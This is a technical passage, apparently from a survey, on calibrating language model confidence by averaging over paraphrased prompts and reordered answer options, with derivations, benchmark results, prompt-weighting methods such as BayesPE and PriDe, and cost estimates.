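The test with GPT-3 showed that better paraphrases improved accuracy, but the calibration result is harder to interpret. Kamoda and colleagues' plots, which use confidences rescaled to a maximum of 1, show that averaging made confidence a better guide to accuracy. They report no ECE and no comparison with temperature scaling, so it is unclear how large the improvement was or whether temperature scaling would have done as well.

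Even rewordings by a capable language model don't guarantee better answers. In Hua's experiment, averaging over text-davinci-003's own rewordings lowered accuracy on six of the nine question sets and raised it on none. The largest drop was on the nutrition questions, from 72% to 65%. With 100 questions in each set, some of these changes are surely noise, and Hua's team call the overall effect minimal. Still, the results don't suggest that averaging improves accuracy enough to justify running the extra prompts. Kozodoi's team found a more encouraging, though also small, gain with a newer model.

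### Models that return only text

Most of these experiments needed token probabilities. Without them, one has to estimate the probabilities under each prompt from repeated samples, which takes many more runs. *Calibrating the Confidence of Large Language Models by Eliciting Fidelity* (2024) makes this point about the version of CAPE that reorders the options. With *K* orders and *M* samples for each, a question takes *K* × *M* runs, so ten orders with 20 samples each would take 200. *M* usually has to be large for an accurate estimate.

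An approach that takes less compute is to keep the total number of samples fixed and spread them over more prompts. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) tried this with Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, using 12 samples per question. All 12 can come from a single wording, or they can be split among several paraphrases, up to one sample for each of 12. Calibration improved on every measure as the samples covered more paraphrases. Since the number of samples stayed the same, this is good evidence that varying the wording improves calibration beyond what resampling alone achieves.

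The same paper found that changing the sampling temperature, which controls how varied a model's output is, improved calibration only by reducing accuracy. Paraphrasing improved calibration without reducing accuracy. This result doesn't count against temperature scaling, a different method that adjusts confidence without changing any answers. A more relevant comparison would be between paraphrasing and a correction fitted to the vote shares from a single wording.

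None of these experiments measured calibration for a model that reasons at length before it answers. Weng and colleagues' method wouldn't work on such a model without changes, because it reads the answer from the first token of the reply, and a reasoning model answers at the end. One would have to let the model finish reasoning under every prompt, probably several times, and count the answers. There might be more miscalibration for averaging to correct in these models, since Nakkiran's team found that calibration broke down when models wrote out their reasoning first. But each run would also take far more compute, and a correction fitted to one prompt would save correspondingly more of it.

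## Averaging over the order of answer options

Changing the order of multiple-choice options is the cleanest test of averaging because, unlike rewording, it doesn't change the question's meaning, and one can run every possible order. If averaging can cancel errors caused by how a question is presented, it should do so in this case.

A few questions don't allow their options to be reordered freely. "None of the above" makes no sense at the top of a list, and "both A and B" changes its meaning when other options move into positions A and B. One has to keep such options in place or drop the question.

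### Letters and positions

When a new order changes the answer, the model may favour a position in the list, such as the last, or a letter, such as "A". Normally one can't tell which, because the first option is always labelled A. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) studied 20 models. On MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark, they moved the correct answer to the same letter in every question. LLaMA-30B answered 68.2% of questions correctly when the correct answer was always at A and 41.2% when it was always at D. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy ranged from 60.9% at D to 74.2% at C.

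To separate the effect of an option's letter from that of its position, they changed the prompt in two ways. In one version they shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C, which breaks the link between letter and position and leaves only the effect of the letters. In the other they removed the letters and had the model choose an option by its text, which leaves only the effect of position. They then computed accuracy separately for each position of the correct answer and took the standard deviation. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points with the normal prompt, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters, so the model's bias came mostly from the letters.

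Removing the letters lowered the spread by 6.4 points on average, but raised it from 7.5 to 9.6 for Llama 2 13B. Without letters, Zheng and colleagues had to score the open models by the probability of each option's full text, and this change in scoring could itself affect the spread. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, still describes the direction of option bias as disputed.

Averaging works however this dispute is resolved, because reordering changes each option's letter and position together. Below, "slot bias" means the combined effect of letter and position.

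### When averaging cancels the bias

Suppose a question has $N$ options and one runs the $N$ cyclic shifts of the list: ABCD, then BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Each option then visits each slot exactly once. Suppose also that the log-probability of option $j$ under shift $k$ is a content score $s_j$ plus the bias $b$ of the slot it occupies:

$$\log p_k(j) = s_j + b_{\text{slot}(j,k)} - \log Z_k$$

Here $Z_k$ is whatever number makes the probabilities under shift $k$ sum to one. Averaging over the shifts gives

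$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_k \log p_k(j) = s_j + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} b_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \log Z_k$$

The last two terms are the same for every option, so rescaling the probabilities to sum to one removes them. The geometric average therefore depends only on the content scores, however strong the slot bias is.

The arithmetic average doesn't remove the slot bias exactly, as the normalized geometric average does. For example, suppose the content of a question favours option X over option Y by 0.5 in log-odds, and the slot bias adds 1.5 to whichever option comes first. X then has log-odds of 2.0 (a probability of 0.88) when it is listed first and −1.0 (0.27) when it is listed second. The arithmetic average of the two probabilities is 0.57, while the geometric average is 0.62, which is the probability for log-odds of 0.5. If the bias were 5, the arithmetic average would drop to 0.50 and the geometric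 average would still be 0.62.

The arithmetic average at least picks the right option when there are two, but with three it can pick the wrong one if only cyclic shifts are used. Suppose that, based on content alone, the first option has probability 0.58, the second 0.42 and the third practically zero, and that each slot multiplies an option's odds by four compared with the slot before it. The second option comes directly after the first in two of the three shifts, so the bias favors it over the first in both. The first option's probabilities across the shifts are 0.26, 0.26 and 0.96, which average 0.49, so the second option wins. Using all six orders raises the first option's average to 0.54.

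Running every order quickly becomes impractical, because $N$ options require $N!$ runs, which is 24 for four options, 120 for five and over 3.6 million for ten. Cyclic shifts require only $N$ runs. An order and its reverse require two, but Ok, Park and Lee (2026) show in *One Bias Score, Two Factors* that this pair cancels only part of the bias. With four options, reversal swaps A with D and B with C, so a preference for earlier options cancels, but a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones remains.

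The geometric average cancels the bias but keeps any overconfidence in the content scores, so the 0.62 in the example is well calibrated only if those scores are. The arithmetic average also pulls probabilities towards the middle. Under this derivation that is an error, but it may help an overconfident model, which may partly explain why the arithmetic average did so much better than the geometric average in Weng's experiments with templates.

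### Estimating the bias once

The two runs in the example also reveal the bias itself. The first slot has log-odds of 2.0 when X occupies it and 1.0 when Y does, and the average is 1.5, exactly the slot bias. The content cancels this time because each option has occupied the slot once. Zheng and colleagues built a method called PriDe on this observation. For a four-option benchmark it works as follows:

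1. Pick 5% of the questions at random and run all four cyclic shifts on each.
2. For each of these questions, average the log-probabilities of each letter over the shifts and rescale, which gives the letter bias for that question.
3. Average these estimates over the questions to get one bias for the whole benchmark.
4. Run each remaining question once, divide each letter's probability by its estimated bias, and rescale.

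Suppose the estimated bias is 1.5 in log-odds and a new two-option question gives the first option 0.90, or log-odds of 2.2. Subtracting 1.5 leaves 0.7, so the corrected probability is 0.67. The correction has the same form as contextual calibration, but the estimate comes from real questions instead of an empty input, and it needs no labels. (For the questions in the first step, PriDe uses the arithmetic average of the four runs as the answer, although its own assumptions favour the geometric one.)

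The average number of runs per question is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15. The table shows changes in points, averaged over the 20 models, on ARC-Challenge (science questions with four options) and CommonsenseQA (five options).

| | Runs per question | Change in spread across letters | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, PriDe | 1.15 | −5.6 | +1.3 |
| ARC-Challenge, cyclic average | 4 | −8.6 | +5.7 |
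| CommonsenseQA, PriDe | 1.2 | −6.9 | +1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA, cyclic average | 5 | −11.2 | +7.9 |

PriDe reduced the spread about 60% as much as cyclic averaging did, using a small fraction of the extra runs, but it improved accuracy less than a quarter as much. If one fixed letter bias were the whole problem, the two methods should have given nearly the same answers, so cyclic averaging must also correct something else.

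A PriDe estimate from one subject area also worked on others, though accuracy dropped slightly when the areas were very different. PriDe needs token probabilities, which GPT-3.5-turbo did not return, so Zheng and colleagues approximated them by drawing 100 answers per prompt. The figure of 1.15 runs therefore has little practical meaning for such a model. *GYROval* concludes that reordering the options is the only workable remedy when an API returns only text.

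### Accuracy gains and calibration gains

Most of this literature measures accuracy rather than calibration. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, describe a majority vote over ten random orders as "calibrating" the model, but they report only how often the vote is right. Zheng and colleagues do list average confidences. After cyclic averaging, GPT-3.5-turbo has an average confidence of only 0.408 while getting about 70% of its answers right. This apparent extreme underconfidence is probably an artefact, because none of the listed values exceeds 0.475, the highest possible value for four options if a program converts log-probabilities to probabilities and then mistakenly repeats the conversion.

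Khan, L and Misri (2026) measured calibration properly in *Bits or permutations?* They ran two small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, on 1,200 questions from four benchmarks and took the arithmetic average over four cyclic shifts of the answer options. They also tested compressed versions that store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16.

| | Average confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
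|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, one order | 0.68 | 49% | 0.182 | 0.687 |
| 0.6B, four orders | 0.58 | 55% | 0.032 | 0.721 |
| 1.7B, one order | 0.91 | 67% | 0.240 | 0.777 |
| 1.7B, four orders | 0.80 | 71% | 0.084 | 0.796 |
| 0.6B compressed, one order | 0.68 | 35% | 0.332 | 0.560 |
| 0.6B compressed, four orders | 0.39 | 48% | 0.087 | 0.658 |

These improvements in ECE are large, and bigger than most of those from paraphrasing. For the uncompressed 0.6B model, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank by 0.15, about 0.10 from lower confidence and 0.05 from higher accuracy. For the 1.7B model, lower confidence accounted for three quarters of the improvement.

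Khan and colleagues didn't compare averaging over option orders with fitting a temperature to a single order. A fitted temperature would presumably have closed much of the gap too, but it couldn't have raised accuracy by four or five points. Averaging over paraphrases mostly lacked this advantage.

Averaging can overshoot, as it did with the compressed model. Compression left the model with a severe slot bias, and it chose A 78% of the time. Because its answers depended so much on the order, averaging cut its confidence from 0.68 to 0.39, well below its new accuracy of 48%. The model went from very overconfident to underconfident, as one would expect from the theory of averaged forecasts when the forecasts disagree strongly.

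Other calibration results don't isolate the effect of option order. In CAPE, Jiang and colleagues also vary the templates. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) averages over rotations of a 20-option list, corrects for label bias, and then fits a temperature. For Granite-3.3-8B, the rotations alone raised accuracy from 65.7% to 81.0%. The report gives ECE only for the raw output (0.293) and the complete procedure (0.052), so it's unclear how much the rotations improved calibration. Correcting for label bias after the rotations changed accuracy by at most 1.6 points for any of the six models, which makes sense if the rotations had already cancelled most of that bias.

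Extra runs can also help just by averaging out randomness. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) controls for this in language models that grade texts on a five-point scale. It compares ten runs per item with balanced rotations of the scale to ten runs with the same order. Grades averaged over the rotations agreed better with human graders in 8 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the other four were inconclusive. The clear gains came from the models with the strongest position bias. For models with little bias, reordering may help no more than repeating the prompt.

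### Order effects in current models

Whether current models are biased enough to justify the extra runs depends on how the models are used. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct MMLU answer to each of the four positions in turn. The table gives the accuracy gap, in points, between the best and worst positions.

| | English, direct answer | English, reasoning first | Chinese, reasoning first |
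|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

Asking the model to think step by step reduced the effect for most models in English, although the same instruction had done little for GPT-3.5-turbo in 2023. Li and colleagues also describe models with a built-in thinking mode as nearly unaffected. But the bias returned outside English, and GPT-5.2's result in Chinese shows that a small effect in English doesn't guarantee a small effect in other languages.

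Option order matters very little on questions that are easy for a model. In *Maya a1* (2026), at least one rotation of the options changed Gemma 4 31B's answer on 0% to 2.4% of items in three small sets, on which it was at least 96% accurate. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the options of law-school admission questions and found that answers changed on 0.5% to 6.2% of items for leading models such as GPT-5, compared with 25% to 30% for small ones. The changes corrected wrong answers about as often as they spoiled right ones, so the small models appear to have been unstable without favouring any position.

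But a low rate of changed answers doesn't prove that the slot bias is gone. If the content favours an option by 5 in log-odds, a bias of 1.5 can't change the answer. The bias becomes visible when the content gives the model little evidence for any option. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) had models answer legal questions from the options alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the last option 45% of the time and the first 7.7% of the time. Its accuracy was 12% when the correct answer came first and 65% when it came last. Hard questions, for which calibrated confidence is most useful, are probably closer to this case than to the easy sets.

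Benchmark scores can also hide order effects. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some models avoid option D. Yet one run in the original order gave nearly the same accuracy as the average over four placements of the correct answer, because the benchmark's correct answers are spread about evenly over the letters. Reordering may therefore be unnecessary for an overall score, but it might still be needed by someone who relies on the confidence of each answer.

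### What remains when the bias depends on the question

The derivation holds even if the slot bias differs between questions, because each question's average uses only its own orders. It fails if the bias also changes with the order of the options, for example if an option gains from being next to a similar one. Khan and colleagues' data allow a check of this, because they averaged once over the four shifts of the original list and once over the four shifts of the reversed list. If each option's score were the sum of a content score and a slot bias, the two geometric averages would be identical.

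Averaging over the two lists of orders did not always give the same answer. For the compressed 0.6B model, the two geometric averages disagreed on 27% of questions and the two arithmetic averages on 31%, compared with 64% for two single orders, one from each list. In the uncompressed models, averaging arithmetically over four orders cut the disagreement from 42% to 19% for the smaller model and from 28% to 15% for the larger. Averaging over a set of orders therefore removes about half of the instability in these models, but the answer still depends on which set is used. Both models are very small, so the remaining disagreement is probably lower in larger ones.

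PriDe makes the stronger assumption that one bias fits every question. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) gives a reason to doubt it. In two political-science studies, a model called JEV compared pairs of statements in both orders. Swapping the order changed its choice on 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in the other. Repeating identical requests changed only 1.4% of choices, so most of the reversals weren't random. The reversals went in different directions in the two studies, so one correction estimated on both together would fit neither.

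Ok and colleagues tested whether a single letter bias explains the order effects, using 41 open models and 12 benchmarks. If it did, dividing out the bias should make a model's answers agree across orders. PriDe, which does this, spread the changing answers more evenly over the letters, but the share of questions with changing answers stayed almost the same. Multiplying each option's probabilities from an order and its reverse, which amounts to a geometric average of two runs, removed about a third of the changes. On questions with at least three options, the accuracy difference between the best and worst letter for the correct answer fell from 16.7 points to 9.6 with PriDe, 8.2 with the reversal and 5.3 with both.

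On many of the questions where the model's answer stopped changing with option order, it settled on a wrong answer. With the reversal method, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the share of questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points. In about nine out of ten of these new cases, that wrong answer had already been the model's most frequent choice across the different orders. Changing the order had only occasionally led the model to a different answer, and averaging can't correct a mistake that the model makes in most orders.

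## Weighting the prompts and limiting the number of runs

Option orders should have equal weights, because the slot bias cancels only if every option appears in every slot equally often. This reason doesn't apply to templates. A template may confuse the model or push it towards a label, and an equal average gives it as much influence as the best one. With some labelled questions, one can give better templates more weight, and then save runs by dropping those with almost no weight.

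### Weights from labelled questions

In *Bayesian prompt ensembles* (2024), Tonolini, Massiah and colleagues treat the prompt as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity with its own probability distribution. They start with $N$ prompts that have the same meaning and consider them equally good. Labelled examples then shift the distribution towards prompts that give correct answers a high probability. The output for a new input $x$ is a weighted arithmetic average over the prompts $a_i$:

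$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, p(y \mid x, a_i)$$

Their method, BayesPE, chooses the weights that maximise

$$\sum_i w_i L_i - \sum_i w_i \log w_i, \qquad L_i = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \log p(y_j \mid x_j, a_i)$$

Here $L_i$ is the sum of the log-probabilities that the model, given prompt $i$, assigns to the correct answers on $M$ labelled examples. The first term favours prompts with a high $L_i$. The second term is the entropy of the weights, which is highest when they are all equal.

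Tonolini and colleagues find the maximum with a numerical optimiser, but there is an exact solution. Since the weights must sum to one, add a multiplier $\lambda$ for that condition and set the derivative with respect to $w_i$ to zero:

$$L_i - \log w_i - 1 - \lambda = 0$$

So $\log w_i$ equals $L_i$ plus a constant that is the same for every prompt, and

$$w_i = \frac{e^{L_i}}{\sum_k e^{L_k}}$$

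The numerator of a prompt's weight is its likelihood, the product of the probabilities the model assigned to the correct answers when given that prompt. The weights follow from Bayes' rule with equal prior probabilities for the prompts.

The weights quickly concentrate on the prompts with the lowest log loss. If one prompt's average log loss over $M$ examples is lower than another's by $d$, its weight is $e^{Md}$ times as large. With an advantage of 0.05 per example, the ratio is 1.6 after 10 examples, 12 after 50 and about 22,000 after 200. But an advantage of 0.05 over 50 examples can easily be luck. If the difference between the two prompts' log losses has a standard deviation of 0.5 across examples, its average over 50 examples has a standard error of 0.07.

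Without labels, BayesPE is the plain average, and with unlimited labels it puts all the weight on one prompt. That is a weakness if different prompts are good at different questions. Suppose template A gives the correct answer a probability of 0.90 on arithmetic questions and 0.50 on history, while template B gives 0.50 and 0.88. With equally many questions of each kind, A has a log loss of 0.399 and B has 0.410. After 1,000 examples, A would get about 76,000 times as much weight as B, even though an equal average of the two has a lower log loss than either, at 0.364. The formula gives the most weight to the prompt that does best alone, which isn't necessarily the one that contributes most to a mixture.

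### Results with five prompts

Tonolini and colleagues tested BayesPE on ten classification tasks, including sentiment, topics and spam, with five open models of 7 to 40 billion parameters. They ran each model on each task with instructions only and again with five worked examples in each prompt, for a total of 100 experiments. To vary the prompts, they had GPT-3.5-turbo reword one handwritten instruction per task. Each experiment used five prompts, 50 labelled examples to set the weights and 200 test examples. They repeated each experiment ten times with new random draws.

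The first column of the table gives the paper's reported average change in ECE, relative to one random prompt. The other two columns give averages of the ECEs listed in the paper's appendix, each over 50 experiments. "Best single prompt" means the prompt with the highest accuracy on the labelled examples.

| | Reported change in ECE | Mean ECE, instructions only | Mean ECE, with worked examples |
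|---|---|---|---|
| One random prompt | | 0.259 | 0.259 |
| Equal weights | −20.0% | 0.257 | 0.229 |
| Best single prompt | −26.3% | 0.240 | 0.211 |
| BayesPE | −32.1% | 0.229 | 0.197 |

The ranking is the same in all three columns, but the appendix gives much smaller gains. Over all 100 experiments, mean ECE falls by 6% with equal weights, 13% with the best single prompt and 18% with BayesPE. Taking the percentage change in each experiment and then averaging also gives about 6% for equal weights, so the method of averaging doesn't seem to explain the smaller gains.

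Equal averaging barely changed ECE when the prompts contained only instructions. It helped when the prompts also contained worked examples, which differed from prompt to prompt. The reworded instructions may have varied too little, or they may have led the model to make the same errors.

In the reported results, equal weighting also lowered AUROC by 3.9%, while the best single prompt raised it by 15.8% and BayesPE by 23.7%. Results in the appendix suggest that averaging doesn't usually harm discrimination, since equal weights raised AUROC in 69 of the 100 experiments and lowered it in 24. In 21 of those 24, a single prompt already scored below 0.5, meaning it ranked the classes the wrong way round, and averaging made the reversed ranking more consistent. In one spam experiment AUROC fell from 0.208 to 0.085, a drop of 59%, and a few drops that large can pull down an average of percentages.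 This AUROC also seems to measure how well the probabilities separate the classes, not how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

More surprisingly, one good prompt had a lower ECE than five averaged prompts. This is probably partly because prompt quality varied a lot in these older models. Choosing one prompt removes the bad ones, while an equal average of five gives each bad one a weight of 20%. But bad prompts can't be the only reason. In a further test with Mistral 7B, Tonolini and colleagues generated 90 prompts per task and kept the 30 with the highest likelihood on labelled data. Averaging ten of these equally still raised ECE slightly on two of three tasks, while the best single prompt lowered it on all three. This fits the theory that averaging makes forecasts underconfident when they are already fairly well calibrated.

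Weighting the prompts equally can also beat using the best single prompt. On one topic-classification task, Tonolini and colleagues used ten prompts that differed in wording, worked examples and the order of the options. ECE was 0.222 for a random prompt, 0.155 for the best single prompt chosen on 50 examples, and 0.084 for equal weights. Learning the weights with BayesPE added almost nothing, giving 0.081. When only the wording varied, the best prompt and the equal average had similar ECEs, 0.099 and 0.092.

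The fitted weights were probably flatter than the exact formula would make them. When MPT-30B sorted YouTube comments into spam and not spam, with worked examples in the prompt, a single prompt had an average log loss of 1.14 and a standard deviation of 0.19 between draws. Over 50 examples, a gap of 0.19 makes one prompt more than 13,000 times as heavy as another, so BayesPE should have performed like a single prompt. Its log loss was 0.76, the same as with equal weights. The optimiser took at most 100 small steps, so it may have stopped long before the maximum. Anyone who uses the exact formula could therefore end up with a more lopsided ensemble than the one in these experiments. (Dividing every $L_i$ by a constant would flatten the weights again.)

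More importantly, none of the baselines recalibrates a single prompt, although 50 labelled examples were available for it. On IMDb film reviews, MPT-30B with worked examples had an AUROC of 0.966 under a random prompt but an ECE of 0.375. It separated positive reviews from negative ones very well, but its probabilities leaned heavily towards one label. BayesPE lowered the ECE to 0.260 and the Brier score from 0.374 to 0.277, which is still worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5. Platt scaling can shift all the log-odds by a constant, so it would presumably have removed much more of this error using the same labels.

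### Weights that depend on the input

BayesPE gives a prompt the same weight for every input. Slyman, Tanjim and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*, let the weights vary. Their model, GPT-4o, acts as a judge that decides which of two generated images people would prefer. A prompt that mentions lighting may work well for photographs and badly for abstract art. They therefore sort unlabelled images into groups by visual similarity and learn a set of weights $w_{zi}$ for each group $z$. A new image can belong partly to several groups:

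$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x) \sum_i w_{zi}\, p(y \mid x, a_i)$$

The experiments used 5, 10 or 15 prompts and between 5 and 50 labelled comparisons. The test set was 14,400 pairs of images from HPSv2, a collection of human preferences. ECE was 36% lower than with equal weights, and the F1 score, a measure of how good the classifications are, was 1.8% higher. Plain BayesPE had a somewhat lower F1 score than equal weights in this test.

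Their second benchmark, MJBench, is less informative about calibration. It pairs images that share a caption but show people from different backgrounds, and Slyman and colleagues argue that an unbiased judge should be 50% confident in each. A method can therefore do well just by lowering its confidence, and one that always gave a confidence of 0.5 would get a perfect score.

*ELPO* (2025) weights each prompt's vote by its capability. It searches for good prompts with a bandit algorithm, which tests candidates more often if they have done well. The method is designed to raise accuracy, so it provides no evidence on calibration. Weng and colleagues also cite a method that weights prompts without labelled data, and another that applies a temperature fitted on one prompt to other prompts. If this transfer works well, people who often change their template would need fewer new labels.

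### Where the cost comes from

An ensemble of $N$ prompts takes $N$ runs per input. Paraphrases of an instruction only have to be written once per task, but rewording every question takes more computation because each new question needs an extra call to generate the new text. Fitting BayesPE on $M$ labeled examples takes another $N \times M$ runs, or 250 for five prompts and 50 examples, plus a second or two of ordinary computation. Labeling the examples will often cost more than those runs.

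Batching lets the hardware process several prompts at the same time. If the hardware has spare capacity, five prompts take little longer than one. They still require extra computation, and a customer who pays by the token pays for all five.

Reusing a shared prefix removes some computation. In a typical language model, the computation for a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. If five prompts start with the same long document and differ only in the instruction at the end, the model can process the document once and reuse the results. BayesPE puts the instruction first, so its prompts can't reuse the computation for the document that follows. Moving the instruction to the end would allow this, but it would also change the prompt, so one would have to measure calibration again.

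Another way to reduce the number of runs is to use only the prompts with the largest weights. Tonolini and colleagues fitted weights for 20 prompts with Mistral 7B, then ran between one and ten of them on each new input. On Amazon reviews, with worked examples in the prompt, log loss was about 0.189 with one prompt. With more prompts, it fell to about 0.169 with BayesPE's weights and 0.178 with equal weights, and BayesPE reached 0.169 within five prompts. The difference was larger on DBPedia, where the task is to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. With five prompts and no worked examples, log loss was 0.65 with BayesPE's weights and 0.77 with equal weights.

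Testing a large pool of prompts also takes many runs. To reduce the number, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, run a small, balanced sample of the template-question combinations. They then fit a statistical model in which each template has a quality $\theta_i$, each question has a difficulty $\beta_j$, and the log-odds of a correct answer are $\theta_i - \beta_j$. On MMLU, this estimated how accuracy varied across 100 templates using 2% of the combinations, as many runs as it would normally take to test two templates. The method can find promising templates, but it estimates only accuracy, so the language model could still be badly overconfident when using the most accurate template.

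Finally, distillation trains a second model, the student, to predict the ensemble's averaged probabilities in one run. The ensemble first labels a large set of inputs with these probabilities, and the student learns from them. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) applies distillation to uncertainty estimates and covers BayesPE among its methods. For example, labelling 10,000 inputs with five prompts takes 50,000 runs. The student then saves four runs per input, so it makes up for the labelling runs after 12,500 inputs, not counting training. A student that learns only the average can't show whether the prompts agreed. It may also be poorly calibrated on inputs unlike its training data.

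### How many prompts are enough

The Brier score gives a rough answer. Suppose one draws $N$ prompts at random from a very large pool. Let $\mu$ be the mean probability of "yes" over the whole pool and $\sigma^2$ the variance between its prompts. The expected Brier score of the average is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\bar p_N - y)^2\right] = (\mu - y)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

Only the last term depends on $N$, so going from one prompt to $N$ achieves a share $1 - 1/N$ of the largest improvement possible from equal averaging over this pool. Five prompts achieve 80% of it, ten achieve 90% and twenty achieve 95%, however strongly the prompts' errors are correlated. If the pool looked like the five templates in the running example and "yes" were correct, the expected score would be 0.177 with one prompt, 0.117 with five, 0.110 with ten and 0.106 with twenty, and no number of prompts would bring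 it below 0.102.

The experiments roughly agree, though few show a clear plateau. In the tests with Mistral 7B, log loss generally fell as the number of prompts rose from one to ten. The robot models in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* generally kept improving towards the full 20 rephrasings. Accuracy in Kamoda's experiments also took around 20 prompts to stabilise, later than the formula suggests, but that team combined generated answers instead of probabilities.

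ECE doesn't have to follow this curve, as Rahaman and Thiery showed with underconfident networks. Five to ten prompts seem a sensible default if labels aren't available. With labels, one can plot the scores and stop adding prompts when they level off.

### More prompts or more repeats

When a model returns only text, one also has to decide how often to repeat each prompt. Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, analyses a budget of $B$ calls divided between $m$ prompts and $n$ repeats of each. For a yes/no question that gets "yes" with probability $p$, he defines the self-consistency error as the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. This is the chance that a new answer differs from the model's usual one. To estimate its average over a task, one computes the share of minority answers for each prompt and averages the shares. Nowak proves that the mean squared error of this estimate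 is at most

$$\frac{1}{8m} + \frac{1}{\pi n} + \frac{1}{2mn}$$

The first term comes from sampling only some of the prompts. The second comes from a bias: with few repeats, the minority share tends to be too low, and with a single repeat it is always zero. The third comes from random variation in the answers, and it is fixed once $B$ is fixed. Substituting $n = B/m$ and setting the derivative with respect to $m$ to zero gives

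$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{\pi B}{8}}, \qquad n^* = \sqrt{\frac{8B}{\pi}}$$

With 100 calls, this means about 6 prompts with 16 repeats each. The bound is then 0.046, compared with 0.13 for one prompt repeated 100 times and 0.32 for 100 prompts asked once each. All three bounds are loose. Even the smallest, a squared error of 0.046, corresponds to a typical miss of 0.21 for a quantity that can't exceed 0.5.

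This split doesn't carry over to prompt ensembles. Nowak's "prompts" are different questions from one task, not rewordings of one question, and he estimates how consistent the answers are, not how often they are right. The bias that makes repeats so valuable in his analysis also disappears when one only wants an average probability, since the share of "yes" answers is an unbiased estimate of $p$ even with one repeat. For $m$ random wordings of one question with $n$ samples each, the variance of the averaged share is

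$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{mn}$$

When the total number of calls $mn$ is fixed, the second term stays the same and the first shrinks as $m$ grows, so the best use of each call is a new wording. With 20 calls and a pool like the one in the running example, the variance is 0.082 for one wording, 0.022 for five wordings with four samples each, and 0.011 for twenty wordings. *Mapping from Meaning* found the same pattern when it spread its 12 samples over more paraphrases.

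Repeating prompts can still help if good paraphrases run out, because a garbled new wording can do more harm than a second sample from a good one. Repeats are also necessary to measure disagreement between prompts, because a single answer per wording doesn't show how much the model's answers vary under the same wording.

### An example in tokens and dollars

Suppose a company wants the probability that each of 10,000 email threads contains a complaint. Each thread has 2,000 tokens and is followed by a 100-token instruction. The vendor charges \$2 per million input tokens, \$0.20 per million for input it has already stored, and \$10 per million output tokens (all invented round numbers). A direct answer is one token, which costs too little to matter. The lower half of the table assumes a model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before answering and returns only text.

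| | Runs per thread | Cost without stored input | Cost with stored input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, direct answer | 1 | \$42 | \$42 |
| Five prompts, direct answer | 5 | \$210 | \$66 |
| Fifteen prompts, direct answer | 15 | \$630 | \$126 |
| One prompt, reasoning first | 1 | \$142 | \$142 |
| One prompt sampled five times, reasoning first | 5 | \$710 | \$559 |
| Five prompts, reasoning first | 5 | \$710 | \$566 |

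For direct answers, storing the thread reduces the cost of five prompts from five times that of one prompt to about 1.6 times. This greatly weakens the objection that an ensemble is expensive, although anyone who has labels can still spend less by fitting a correction on one prompt.

With a reasoning model, five prompts cost about four times as much as one, because the model generates new reasoning in every run and stored input saves little. But a single run of this model gives an answer without a probability. The company could prompt the model to state its confidence, which would cost about \$142 in total, and recalibrate the stated confidence with labelled threads. If it wants a vote share instead, it has to pay for several samples anyway, and wording the prompt differently for each of the five adds only \$7, or about 1%.

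## Whether disagreement between prompts predicts wrong answers

That company could use its five differently worded prompts to flag emails for human review, as well as to calculate a vote share. For example, it could flag an email if three prompts lead to "complaint" and two don't. This works only if the model is wrong more often when its prompts disagree. The average alone doesn't show where the prompts disagree, so the company needs to measure disagreement separately.

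### Splitting the uncertainty

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For a yes/no question, entropy is 0 when one answer has all the probability and reaches its maximum of 0.693 at 0.5. A related quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another:

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

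It is zero if the two are equal and positive otherwise. The average divergence of the prompts from their arithmetic average $\bar p$ is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \text{KL}(p_k\,\|\,\bar p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k\sum_y p_k(y)\log p_k(y) - \sum_y\Bigl(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k(y)\Bigr)\log \bar p(y)$$

The double sum on the right is minus the prompts' mean entropy. The bracket is just $\bar p(y)$, so the rest is the entropy of the average. Rearranging gives

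$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)}_{\text{within prompts}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \text{KL}(p_k\,\|\,\bar p)}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

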